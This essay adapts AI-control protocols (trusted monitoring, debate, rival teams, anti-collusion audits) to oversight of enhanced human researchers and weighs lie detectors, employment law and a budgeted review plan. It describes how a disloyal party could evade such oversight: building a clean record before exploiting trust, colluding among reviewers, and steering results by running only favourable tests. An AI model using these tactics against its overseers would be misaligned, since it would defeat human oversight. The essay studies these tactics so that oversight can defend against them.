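Many of the difficulties of overseeing AI systems would remain when overseeing enhanced humans, because they come from the overseer. Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement that varies with context, disagreement over values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify the work. Overseeing a few people instead of thousands of AI agents mostly helps with attention.

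### What each protocol must change

| Protocol | What it assumes about AI systems | Does this hold for people? | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitoring | Developers can run the same case thousands of times to learn what reviewers miss | No, but people produce much less work | Read all high-stakes work; plant new errors for each test; allow for wide margins of error |
| Prover-verifier scheme | Developers can train a system to be checkable and reset it between questions | No, though a formal proof needs neither | Require formal proofs where possible and numbered steps elsewhere; question two researchers separately |
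| Debate | Developers can question an earlier copy of a debater and undo what it has learned about the judge | No | Have both experts define their terms in advance; rotate judges; test judges regularly |
| Rival teams | Developers can control what each system sees, though similar models share many errors | Control ends with the working day; errors may be less alike | Use different methods and schools; measure shared errors; settle disputes by experiment |
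| Audits and rewards against collusion | Developers can alter a system's behaviour directly, so they needn't rely on its fear of punishment | No, but people have money, freedom and reputations to lose | Set penalties by the measured chance of detection; reward reports of flaws; don't rely on penalties where the prize is control of a superintelligent system |

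## What law, ethics and morale allow

Enhanced researchers would be people, with legal rights that limit how an overseer may watch and test them. They might also resent some precautions enough to work less hard or leave, and the overseer could then lose more than it gains by preventing misconduct. Lie detectors raise both problems, and they don't identify disloyal researchers well enough to make up for it.

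### Why most alarms would be false

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In its example of ten spies among 10,000 employees, the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compared two settings of the test:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Honest people who fail | Spies who pass | Honest people who pass |
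|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. Honest employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, so failing 16 percent of them produces far more alarms than failing 80 percent of the spies. At the second setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but most of the spies pass. The test then classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but passing everybody would be correct 99.9 percent of the time.

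Disloyalty might be more common among enhanced researchers than spying is in this example, but most alarms would probably still be false. Of those who failed at the first setting, about 5 percent would be disloyal if one researcher in 100 were disloyal, and 36 percent if one in ten were. An overseer who dismissed everyone who failed might be unable to replace them.

Even these figures depend on a more accurate test than the evidence supports. The example uses an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90 percent of the time. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies. Nearly all the studies tested people on a specific event, such as a mock crime, whereas screening questions cover years of someone's life and can leave honest people unsure what counts as a "yes". The committee also warned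 that determined adversaries might be able to make the test less accurate.

It also found some evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups react to the test in ways that resemble lying. If the public distrusted enhanced people, the test might wrongly fail even more of them.

Polygraphs are more useful after a specific incident. Suppose investigators know that one of four people sabotaged the controller program. If one of them fails a test with the same error rates as in the first setting, the chance that she did it rises from 25 percent to about 63 percent. That might justify reviewing her work more closely, but not dismissing her.

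The committee accepted that polygraphs may deter some misconduct and prompt some confessions, largely because people believe they work. Enhanced researchers could lose that belief by reading the committee's review. The committee recommended that agencies treat a failed screening test only as a reason to investigate further, if they use the test at all. The US Energy Department, which runs nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

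### Brain scans

In 2003 the committee found that no alternative, including measurements of brain activity, had outperformed the polygraph. Several laboratories have since used brain scanners to tell volunteers' lies from truth, sometimes with high accuracy. But experiments have found that accuracy can fall sharply when people try to defeat the scanner. In 2012 a US federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude such a scan from a fraud trial.

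A more basic problem is that a scanner may be detecting something other than lying. In 2024 Sangil Lee and colleagues trained a program to recognise deception from brain activity while people played a game for money. The program could also predict choices in a similar task without deception, which suggests that much of what it had learned wasn't about lying. They found a way to remove some of the misleading signal, which is progress. But recognising a lie in a laboratory game is much easier than recognising a disloyal aim that someone has kept secret for years.

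A scanner would also have to be very accurate. If one researcher in 100 is disloyal and the scanner catches 80 percent of disloyal people, most alarms will be false unless it wrongly flags fewer than about one in 124 honest people. The polygraph in the committee's example wrongly flags one in six.

### Who may use a lie detector

American law restricts private employers' use of lie detectors much more than governments'. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered after wrongly failing polygraphs. Congress responded with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008), the Act generally prevents private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or employees. Its definition of a lie detector includes similar devices for judging honesty, so it probably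 covers brain scanners. In the few cases where a private employer may use a polygraph, the employee must get written notice beforehand and can refuse or stop the test.

None of this applies to federal, state or local governments as employers, according to the US Code's *Exemptions* (2020). The federal government may also test consultants and contractors' employees in some defence and nuclear work for counterintelligence purposes. The contractors can't run these tests themselves, according to the regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller (2023). An enhanced researcher would therefore have far more protection at a private laboratory than at a government one doing the same work.

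The more general test in European law is whether monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Data-protection regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, because employers have so much power over them, so a signed form is rarely enough. Genetic and health data get extra protection. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read his private messages. It said courts should consider whether the employer gave clear notice and whether something less intrusive would have worked. An overseer could probably justify keeping a full history of changes to the controller program, but would find it much harder to justify reading a researcher's messages to her sister.

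Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A lie detector that relied on signs of fear would probably break this rule, but it is less clear whether one that claimed to detect lying directly would. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security. European human rights law still applies to them, but courts usually give governments more freedom in such cases.

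Laws on neural data (information recorded from a person's nervous system) are newer and patchier. Colorado and California added it to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws in 2025. Colorado's law mostly excludes employees, while California's includes them but applies to businesses rather than government agencies. Chile went further in 2021 by adding protection for brain activity to its constitution, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered an American company to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. These laws would make it harder for a private employer to scan researchers, but most would do little to stop a government.

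### Distrusting people for a trait they didn't choose

Suppose an overseer required extra checks for everyone with an enhanced genome. A woman whose parents selected her as an embryo could reasonably object that she had done nothing to earn this distrust. There is no evidence that enhanced people are less honest than others. Even if they were less honest on average, she could say that the overseer was judging her by other people's conduct. Benson-Tilsen suggests that people who choose enhancement may be more willing to break norms, but this does little to justify checking her, because her parents made the choice.

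An adult who had enhanced her own brain would have a slightly weaker complaint, because she chose it. But wanting to be more intelligent isn't a sign of bad character.

Precautions can depend on the task and its stakes, and apply to everyone who does the task. The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The rule applies even to people with spotless records, and few of them take it as an accusation. Anyone in the United States who wants access to certain dangerous pathogens needs a government security check, whether they run the laboratory or work there as a technician.

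Rules that don't single out enhanced people can also give better protection. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for years, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. A rule only for enhanced people would not cover someone like him, but would cover a person who had gained three IQ points because her parents selected her embryo.

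American law supports the same conclusion. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits most employers from using genetic information in decisions about hiring, firing or working conditions, and generally from asking for it. No one born after embryo screening for intelligence has reached working age, so courts haven't had to decide how the Act applies to them. But special checks for everyone with a selected genome would probably violate it, and the employer might not be allowed to find out who has one. However, the Act doesn't let people sue over a neutral rule just because it affects people with some genes more than others.

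### When only enhanced people can do the task

This reply is weaker if only enhanced people can design the controller, because a rule for everyone who designs it would then apply only to them. They might see the rule as the same distrust, worded more politely.

An overseer can check whether a rule targets enhanced people for who they are by asking whether it would impose the same rule on an unenhanced person in the same position. For example, it could refuse to rely on any safety argument that its reviewers can't follow. That rule would have applied to Mochizuki, who is unenhanced, and it would apply to a proof written by an AI system. The rule should also leave enhanced people alone when they do ordinary work. If the overseer audits an enhanced researcher's travel expenses more closely than anyone else's, it is responding to who she is.

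The two-person rule raises a practical difficulty as well as a moral one. The rule works because each person can tell when the other is doing something wrong. If an unenhanced officer watches an enhanced researcher write a proof, he can confirm that she is in the room but not that the proof is honest. The second person would therefore have to be enhanced too. The rule would still be fair, but the two might collude, so it would protect the public less.

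Some precautions can't be restated as rules about a task. An overseer might want unenhanced people to hold a majority on the committee that approves the controller, in case a flaw would benefit enhanced people as a group. The overseer could compare this to asking a judge to step aside when she has a stake in the case, but courts have been reluctant to treat membership of a group as a stake. In 1975 a New York law firm asked Judge Constance Baker Motley, a black woman and former civil rights lawyer, to withdraw from a sex discrimination case. She refused, pointing out that every judge has a sex and a race.

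Enhanced researchers could object that unenhanced committee members would also have reasons to want a controller that favoured them. It would be fairer to include both groups and let either block a design. The overseer could then defend the arrangement as protection for everyone affected, though the overseer would still have to classify people by enhancement. That classification seems justified for a decision that could permanently change who holds power, but not for reviewing an ordinary paper.

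### What researchers can agree to

Many precautions are easier to defend if the enhanced person has agreed to them. An adult can accept a job in which colleagues re-check her work at random, software records every change she makes to a program, and she has to declare her investments. She should know the rules before she gives up another career, and the overseer shouldn't be free to tighten them at will.

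Consent has limits. In the United States, an employment contract generally can't waive an employee's rights under the polygraph law. Consent also means less if a researcher has no realistic alternative. Someone whose parents selected her genome for alignment research, and whose school trained her for nothing else, might feel unable to refuse. Her parents' hopes can't bind her to the job, so she would need an education that left her other options.

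Planting errors deceives reviewers, but this is easy to defend if they have agreed to be tested. The overseer should tell them the results soon afterwards and treat a missed error as information about the review process, not as grounds for punishment. It also has to protect the author whose paper it altered, since a reviewer who isn't told about the test may think the author made an embarrassing mistake.

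Staged bribes and fake emergencies are much harder to justify. They tempt people into wrongdoing they might otherwise never have committed, and can leave researchers unsure whether to believe anything the overseer tells them. Similarly, experimental economists generally refuse to deceive participants because people who expect tricks may stop taking the instructions at face value. An overseer would have a serious problem if researchers mistook a real emergency for a test and ignored it.

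Enhanced researchers must also be free to leave, since making them stay would be forced labour. A contract can reasonably require notice, a handover of notes and continued secrecy about dangerous results. It might also pay a researcher not to work for competitors for a few months. She will still know what she learned, so the overseer should limit access to dangerous findings from the start, as nuclear laboratories do by sharing secrets only with people who need them.

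Restrictions on publication can last longer than the job. In 1980 the US Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, to submit his writing for review. The government took the profits from his book even though it didn't claim that the book revealed classified information. An overseer may need similar powers to restrict publication of a discovery that would make dangerous AI systems easy to build. But secrecy reduces the number of people who can find mistakes, and an overseer could misuse it to hide its own mistakes. A researcher's contract should therefore set a deadline for each review, allow an appeal to someone outside the project and never prevent the researcher from reporting a safety flaw to an independent body.

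### How visible distrust affects effort

People may work less hard when someone shows distrust in them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a two-player game. The agent started with 120 points and could give some to the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift or leave the amount up to the agent.

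Agents gave an average of 23 points when the principal left them free to choose and 17.5 when he required at least 10. The minimum forced the most selfish agents to give more, but others reduced their gifts by a larger total amount. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The overall effect depends on the size of the minimum, because a high one gets more from people who would otherwise give little.

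Later experiments support part of this result. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one set of replications, by Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012, and records the outcome as mixed, although the experiments largely confirmed that hidden costs exist. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) describes several other studies in which some agents gave less when controlled, but principals weren't worse off on average. Resentment therefore seems real, but often too weak to cancel the benefits of control.

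Kessler and Leider also tested whether it matters how people impose the control. They had 464 students play a similar game with a minimum of 4 points, in which pairs could first make a non-binding agreement to give 40. Among pairs that made this agreement, the results were:

| How the minimum came about | Average gift if the other player didn't want a minimum | Average gift if the other player did |
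|---|---|---|
| One player could impose it only on the other | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| One player could impose it on whoever became the agent | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| It applied only if both players agreed to it | 19.8 | 22.2 |

One-sided control clearly reduced gifts. When the rule could fall on either player, the reduction was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. When both had to agree, asking for a minimum increased gifts. The experiment suggests that agreed rules cause less resentment, but it doesn't show that they produce the most effort, because the agents in that version were less generous overall.

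An overseer and an enhanced researcher would also belong to different groups. *Incentives and Group Identity* (Masella, Meier and Zahn, 2012) divided 128 students into two groups, mostly by their taste in paintings, and had them play a version of the game. Control reduced gifts about as much between groups as within them. Within a group, people reacted badly because they hadn't expected a fellow member to control them. Between groups, they expected control more, but for any given expectation they saw it as more hostile. This sense of hostility might be stronger in people who have belonged to a conspicuous minority all their lives than in students who spent a few minutes in an artificial group.

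All these experiments measured small gifts between strangers, so the percentages are weak evidence about professional researchers. But an overseer would depend on something like a gift, because researchers can volunteer doubts about their own work that no reviewer would find. Stricter oversight could miss more errors if it made researchers less willing to report them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that honest researchers make 100 mistakes and report half of them unprompted, and reviewers catch 30 percent of the rest. Together they find 65. If intrusive surveillance raises the reviewers' rate to 40 percent but leads researchers to report only 30 mistakes, they find 58.

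The overseer could reduce this risk by asking researchers to help write the rules and by accepting similar rules itself. For example, if researchers must disclose their investments, the people who approve their work should too.

### Whether suspicion could create disloyalty

Worse, treating enhanced people as suspects might give them a reason to become disloyal. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, over alleged communist ties. It then restricted his movements for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. Nobody knows what he would have done if the government had trusted him, and many other scientists who lost clearances stayed in the United States.

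Broader evidence comes from the China Initiative, an American campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to charges against several academics. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 72 percent didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt mistreated may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving isn't the same as wanting to betray anyone. Still, the survey suggests that suspicion of a group can drive away people the country wants to keep.

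Losing honest people could make a project less trustworthy even if nobody's loyalties changed. Suppose five of 100 candidates are disloyal. If humiliating checks drive away half of the honest candidates, but the disloyal ones stay because they want access, the disloyal share rises from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent.

However, bank staff, pilots and nuclear weapons crews accept close checks without turning against their employers in large numbers. They mostly see the checks as part of the job, and everyone in that job goes through them. The danger of creating disloyalty is therefore a better argument against singling people out than against oversight in general.

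It also matters how well the checks work. Suppose checks double the chance that a researcher will try to sabotage the controller, from 1 percent to 2 percent. The overseer is still better off if the checks stop more than half of all attempts. If they stop only 6 percent, like the random audit in the earlier example, the chance of successful sabotage rises from 1 percent to almost 1.9 percent. An overseer should be most reluctant to use checks that are both insulting and unreliable, such as routine polygraphs. Lean finds invalid steps in a proof far more reliably than a polygraph detects lies, and checking proofs with it gives a mathematician no reason to feel insulted if everyone else's proofs are checked the same way.

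## An oversight plan for thirty enhanced researchers

The following illustration combines the protocols under a fixed budget. Its numbers are invented except where a source is named.

A government employs thirty enhanced researchers to design a controller for a powerful AI system. They produce 400 pieces of work a year, which sixty unenhanced reviewers check. Each reviewer spends 1,000 hours a year reviewing and the rest of the time on training, planted-error tests and records. That gives the overseer 60,000 review hours a year, of which it reserves 6,000 for investigations.

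In this plan, one person spends 150 hours reading a program, which is generous by the standards of academic journals. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of reviewers, found that a first review takes about 4 hours. *The political economy of academic publishing* found an average of 7.35 hours among Austrian social scientists.

### Dividing the hours

The overseer first sorts the work by how well people can check it. Critical programs are those that will control real systems.

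| Work | Pieces | Check | Hours per piece | Pieces checked | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 60 | Lean checks the proof; two people examine the statement and assumptions | 80 | 60 | 4,800 |
| Critical programs | 40 | Three people read everything | 450 | 40 | 18,000 |
| Other programs | 60 | One person reads a random sample | 150 | 12 | 1,800 |
| Experiments | 140 | A rival team repeats a random half | 120 | 70 | 8,400 |
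| Conceptual arguments | 80 | Two researchers debate before five judges | 300 | 50 | 15,000 |
| Research plans | 20 | Three people read each plan | 300 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Total | 400 | | | 252 | 54,000 |

Checking everything would take 78,600 hours, so 148 pieces, or 37 percent, go unchecked. These are 48 programs, 70 experiments and the 30 arguments that nobody currently wants to use. Unchecked work can suggest ideas for more research, but nobody may cite it as a reason to deploy anything.

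The plan also takes up the enhanced researchers' time. If a rival team needs 100 hours to repeat an experiment, and a debate takes two researchers 50 hours each, the thirty researchers will spend 12,000 hours a year checking one another. That is a quarter of their working time if each works 1,600 hours a year.

### What the reviewers would catch

We assume that one piece in ten of every kind has a serious flaw, which makes 40 flawed pieces a year, and that a reviewer who reads a flawed piece notices the flaw 30 percent of the time. Medical referees caught planted errors at about this rate, so we also assume that the extra hours make up for the subtler flaws in enhanced researchers' work. The rate is probably too optimistic for research plans.

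I assume that rival teams notice 60 percent of flaws. Opponents in a debate also spot 60 percent, and when they do, the judges side with them half the time and otherwise accept the flawed argument. Lean rejects the four of the six flawed theorems that have an invalid step, but not the two that have a bad definition or assumption. I also assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is also optimistic.

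The last column shows what happens if the capability gap widens and unenhanced people notice or recognise only half as many flaws:

| Work | Flawed pieces | Caught | Caught if unenhanced people notice half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Critical programs | 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Other programs | 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Experiments | 14 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Conceptual arguments | 8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
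| Research plans | 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Total | 40 | about 15 | about 12 |

Even with the better detection rate, 25 flaws get through. About 15 of them are in work that nobody examined, and reviewers, judges or rivals missed the other ten. Hiring 25 more reviewers to check everything would catch only six or seven of these flaws.

Halving the detection rate cuts the catches that depend on the reviewers' ability from about seven to four. The total falls less sharply because the other eight of the 15 catches come from Lean and the rival teams, which don't depend on that ability. Catches from debates and sampled programs fall by half. Those from critical programs fall by about 40 percent, because three people read each program and can catch some of what the others miss.

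Experiments depend instead on the rivals' honesty. If all the enhanced researchers colluded, the repeated experiments and debates would catch nothing, and the total would fall from 15 to about nine. Combined with the lower detection rate, collusion would reduce it to about seven.

Engels and colleagues conclude from their games that designers should look for oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the other side does. An overseer can apply this by moving work between rows of the table. Each conceptual argument that researchers turn into an experiment saves 180 reviewer hours, and the check no longer gets weaker as the gap grows.

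### Lighter checks after a clean record

If reviewers keep finding no faults, the overseer will want to use their time elsewhere, but it first needs to know how high the fault rate could still be.

Let f be the share of work that has a fault and d the share of faults that reviewers notice. The chance that n independent checks all find nothing is (1 − fd)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit on f. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly

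f = 3/(nd).

After 300 clean checks with d at 0.3, the fault rate could still be as high as 3.3 percent. That limit would be 1 percent (3/n) if reviewers noticed every fault, and 6.7 percent if they noticed only 15 percent of faults.

Drug-safety researchers call the simpler version, 3/n, the rule of three, and use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. An overseer would use planted errors to measure how thorough the checks are, but after the earlier test with 40 of them, d could still be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent. The limit after 300 clean checks could therefore be anywhere from 2.2 to 5.6 percent.

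A good record for the whole group is also weak evidence about any one member. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can be used for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Three hundred checks across thirty researchers gives ten each. For samples this small, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives an exact upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26 percent for ten clean checks. Dividing by a detection rate of 0.3 raises it to 86 percent. The overseer should therefore relax checks for kinds of work rather than for individual researchers.

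The overseer repeats half of all experiments until the limit falls below 5 percent, and then repeats a quarter. Since rivals notice only 60 percent of flaws, reaching that point takes 100 clean repeats, or about 17 months. Repeating fewer experiments frees 4,200 reviewer hours a year, enough for 14 more debates. If one serious flaw is confirmed, the overseer goes back to repeating half.

The researchers would have to improve before they qualified. If one experiment in ten is flawed, rivals should find about six flaws in 100 repeats. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper about showing that a region is nearly free of a parasitic disease, calculates upper limits on prevalence for surveys that find some cases and use a test that misses others. By its method, six flaws in 100 repeats would put the upper limit on the share of flawed experiments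 at about 17 percent. If the rivals suddenly stopped finding flaws, the overseer should plant new errors before relaxing anything, because the rivals might have stopped looking.

### Why a clean record can't justify an irreversible decision

These limits assume that future work will resemble the work already checked, but a disloyal researcher can make sure it doesn't. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives. That person can build a reputation by behaving reliably and, in some situations, then benefit from exploiting it.

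Suppose a researcher has an even chance of eventually joining the committee that approves the controller, where she could let through a flaw worth $10 million to her. Waiting has an expected value of $5 million, while slanting a result today would gain her only $100,000. She therefore does honest work for now, and every check on it finds nothing wrong.

Promoting her slowly won't solve this. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which one party has information and the other, who may have a hidden bias, acts on it. If the possible bias is large, the arrangement that serves both best starts with small stakes and raises them over time. The biased party often behaves well early on, because a biased action would cut off the information before the larger decisions arrive. That incentive is gone in the last round. The model also assumes that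 each biased action is revealed as soon as the round ends, whereas an overseer may never discover a flaw.

Even if everyone were honest, reviewers couldn't tell from a clean record whether work was safe enough for some decisions. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard that a nuclear reactor's core should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage per year. With d at 0.3, reviewers would need 100,000 clean checks to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 pieces of work had a fault. At 252 checks a year, that would take about 400 years.

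The overseer should therefore give no credit for past conduct when a decision is irreversible. A researcher with a clean twenty-year record faces the same full reading, formal proof and isolated trials as a newcomer. Where possible, the overseer should break the decision into stages that people can reverse. If the decision still depends on an argument that none of these checks can settle, the overseer refuses.

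### When something looks wrong

After reviewers confirm a flaw, the overseer must decide whether it can rely on the researcher's other work and whether she is to blame. American regulators use different standards for the two questions, and the plan borrows from both.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't need to prove dishonesty before it re-examines a company's data. It counts a pattern of errors that makes data unreliable as a "wrongful act", even if the cause was incompetence or negligence.

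Blaming a researcher takes more evidence than rejecting a result. The misconduct rules of the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) cover research supported by the Public Health Service. They require the institution to show that a serious departure from accepted practice was more likely than not, and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must also consider credible evidence of honest error. In the plan, if doubt remains after an investigation, nobody uses the result, but the overseer doesn't punish the researcher.

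| Event | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm one flaw | Head of review | Correct it and check any work that relies on it |
| One author has two flaws of the same kind within a year, or there is any sign of altered data | Integrity officer | Audit two years of the author's work |
| A critical program may have a dangerous flaw | Any reviewer, for three days; then the deciding panel | Stop the program or return to the last safe version |
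| Reviewers find less than 15 percent of planted errors | Deciding panel | Approve no new work for critical use until the rate recovers |
| Reviewers appear to have colluded | Integrity officer | Have a newly drawn random panel re-check the work |

The integrity officer gathers the evidence but has no vote on the deciding panel. ORI similarly bars the official who makes the final decision from serving as the integrity officer.

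Stopping work can be dangerous too. Under its *AIP Procedures*, the FDA suspends scientific review of affected applications until it has settled the doubts about the data, but it may continue the review when that is clearly in the interest of public health. An overseer needs a similar exception, because switching off a controller that is already restraining an AI system might be riskier than leaving it on with a known fault.

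A case against a researcher goes through three stages, as under ORI's rules. An assessment determines whether the allegation is credible and specific, an inquiry gathers preliminary facts, and an investigation examines the evidence in full. The researcher sees the evidence, comments on the draft report and can appeal. The overseer keeps copies of all research records from the start, so neither side can lose them.

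She also receives transcripts of witness interviews. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* notes that a similar new right under the American rules could discourage junior scientists from testifying against senior ones. That risk would be greater among thirty colleagues who all know each other. The overseer should therefore rely on re-checking the work wherever it can, since that needs no witnesses.

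If the panel can't follow her defence, she can choose an enhanced colleague to explain it, and the panel can draw another at random to criticise it. If the panel still can't tell who is right, it has shown neither that she committed misconduct nor that the result is sound.

Some of her results may already be in use. FDA's *Compliance Policy* says investigators look for effects on approved applications as well as pending ones. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) describes removing products from the market if their approval rested on fraudulent data. To find and correct work affected by her results, the overseer needs a register of which results each piece of work relies on. Engineers can then replace a doubtful result, return to an earlier design or add safeguards while reviewers repeat the work.

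### An incident the plan catches

One researcher submits twelve experiments a year and leaves out measurements that weaken her results. Rival teams repeat half of her experiments and notice the omission in 60 percent of those, so they have a 30 percent chance of catching her on each experiment and a 91 percent chance of catching her at least twice in a year.

In March a rival team repeats an experiment and gets a weaker effect. It finds eight measurements in the instrument's log that are missing from her table. She calls this a copying mistake and corrects it. In August another team finds the same kind of omission, and the integrity officer orders a wider audit.

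Two flaws don't prove misconduct. An honest researcher with the same output, whose experiments are flawed one time in ten, would have at least two flaws caught in about 5 percent of years. Counting only flaws of the same kind makes this rarer, but the overseer should still expect to audit an honest person occasionally.

Reviewers and rivals re-check her other 22 experiments from the past two years, which takes 2,640 reviewer hours. They find omissions in 17, and all the omissions favour her conclusions. She says a sensor overheated, but the logged temperatures were normal in 15 of the 17. The panel concludes that she probably acted deliberately.

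Three critical programs rely on her results. Engineers revert to earlier versions while reviewers spend 1,350 hours rereading the programs. The case uses 3,990 hours in all, about two thirds of the reserve, so a second case like it in the same year would force the overseer to cut routine checks.

She was caught because she repeated the omissions, and unenhanced people could confirm them by comparing a log with a table. But on average, someone like her would submit six or seven flawed experiments before the second discovery. If she had altered just one crucial experiment, she would have had a 70 percent chance of getting away with it.

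### An incident the plan misses

A group of enhanced researchers prefers a controller that only enhanced people could operate. They suspect that it fails when its sensors respond slowly, so for three years they test it under other conditions. They don't alter any data. Lean accepts their proofs, and three reviewers find each of their research plans reasonable.

Rivals then repeat 100 experiments without finding a fault. Under the rule for extending trust, the overseer repeats only a quarter of experiments from then on. The researchers get lighter checks because their work was careful, even though their evidence as a whole is becoming more misleading.

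Seeing only favourable results can greatly distort an overseer's judgement, even if every result is true. For example, ten possible tests of the controller might include five that would favour it and five that would count against it. Suppose each favourable result doubles the odds that the controller is safe, and each unfavourable one halves them. An overseer who starts at even odds and sees all ten results will still put the probability that it is safe at 50 percent. An overseer who sees only the five favourable results will put it at 97 percent.

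Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, studied a similar problem with a computer model based on the tobacco industry's tactics. Simulated scientists tested whether a new option was better than an old one, and simulated policymakers learned from some of them. A propagandist also sent the policymakers genuine results, but only those that favoured the worse option. In many runs, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The model is simple, and policymakers sometimes counted the same result twice, but it shows how someone can mislead people who reason sensibly from true results.

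The propagandist doesn't need to hide anything. Weatherall and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer. The industry valued his work because it drew attention to causes other than smoking.

Reviewers judged the research plans one at a time. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a whole body of research among the tasks people are bad at supervising. They suggest that researchers periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work. That would help reviewers keep up, but a summary of these three years would also leave out slow sensors.

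The overseer could add a yearly review of the whole programme. Ten reviewers would each spend 60 hours on it, for a total of 600 hours, or a tenth of the reserve. Before reading any results, they would list the tests that the controller was most likely to fail. They would then check which of these nobody had run. The overseer could also pay a rival team to run tests that the main group had neglected.

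To test the yearly review, the overseer could adapt another idea from Bowkis and colleagues, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them. Here, a rival team would assemble sound results that together supported a false conclusion, and the overseer would see whether reviewers noticed what was missing.

Weatherall and colleagues recommend hearing from as many scientists as possible and funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, because small studies are more likely to produce misleading results by chance. These measures would make it harder to hide unfavourable results, but wouldn't help if nobody had run the test.

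An engineer who had worked with sensors might well put slow sensors on the list. A weakness that only an enhanced person could think of would probably be left off unless an honest rival pointed it out. The overseer would still refuse to deploy the controller on a conceptual argument alone, so it would lose three years of work, but the missing test wouldn't have put anyone's life at risk.
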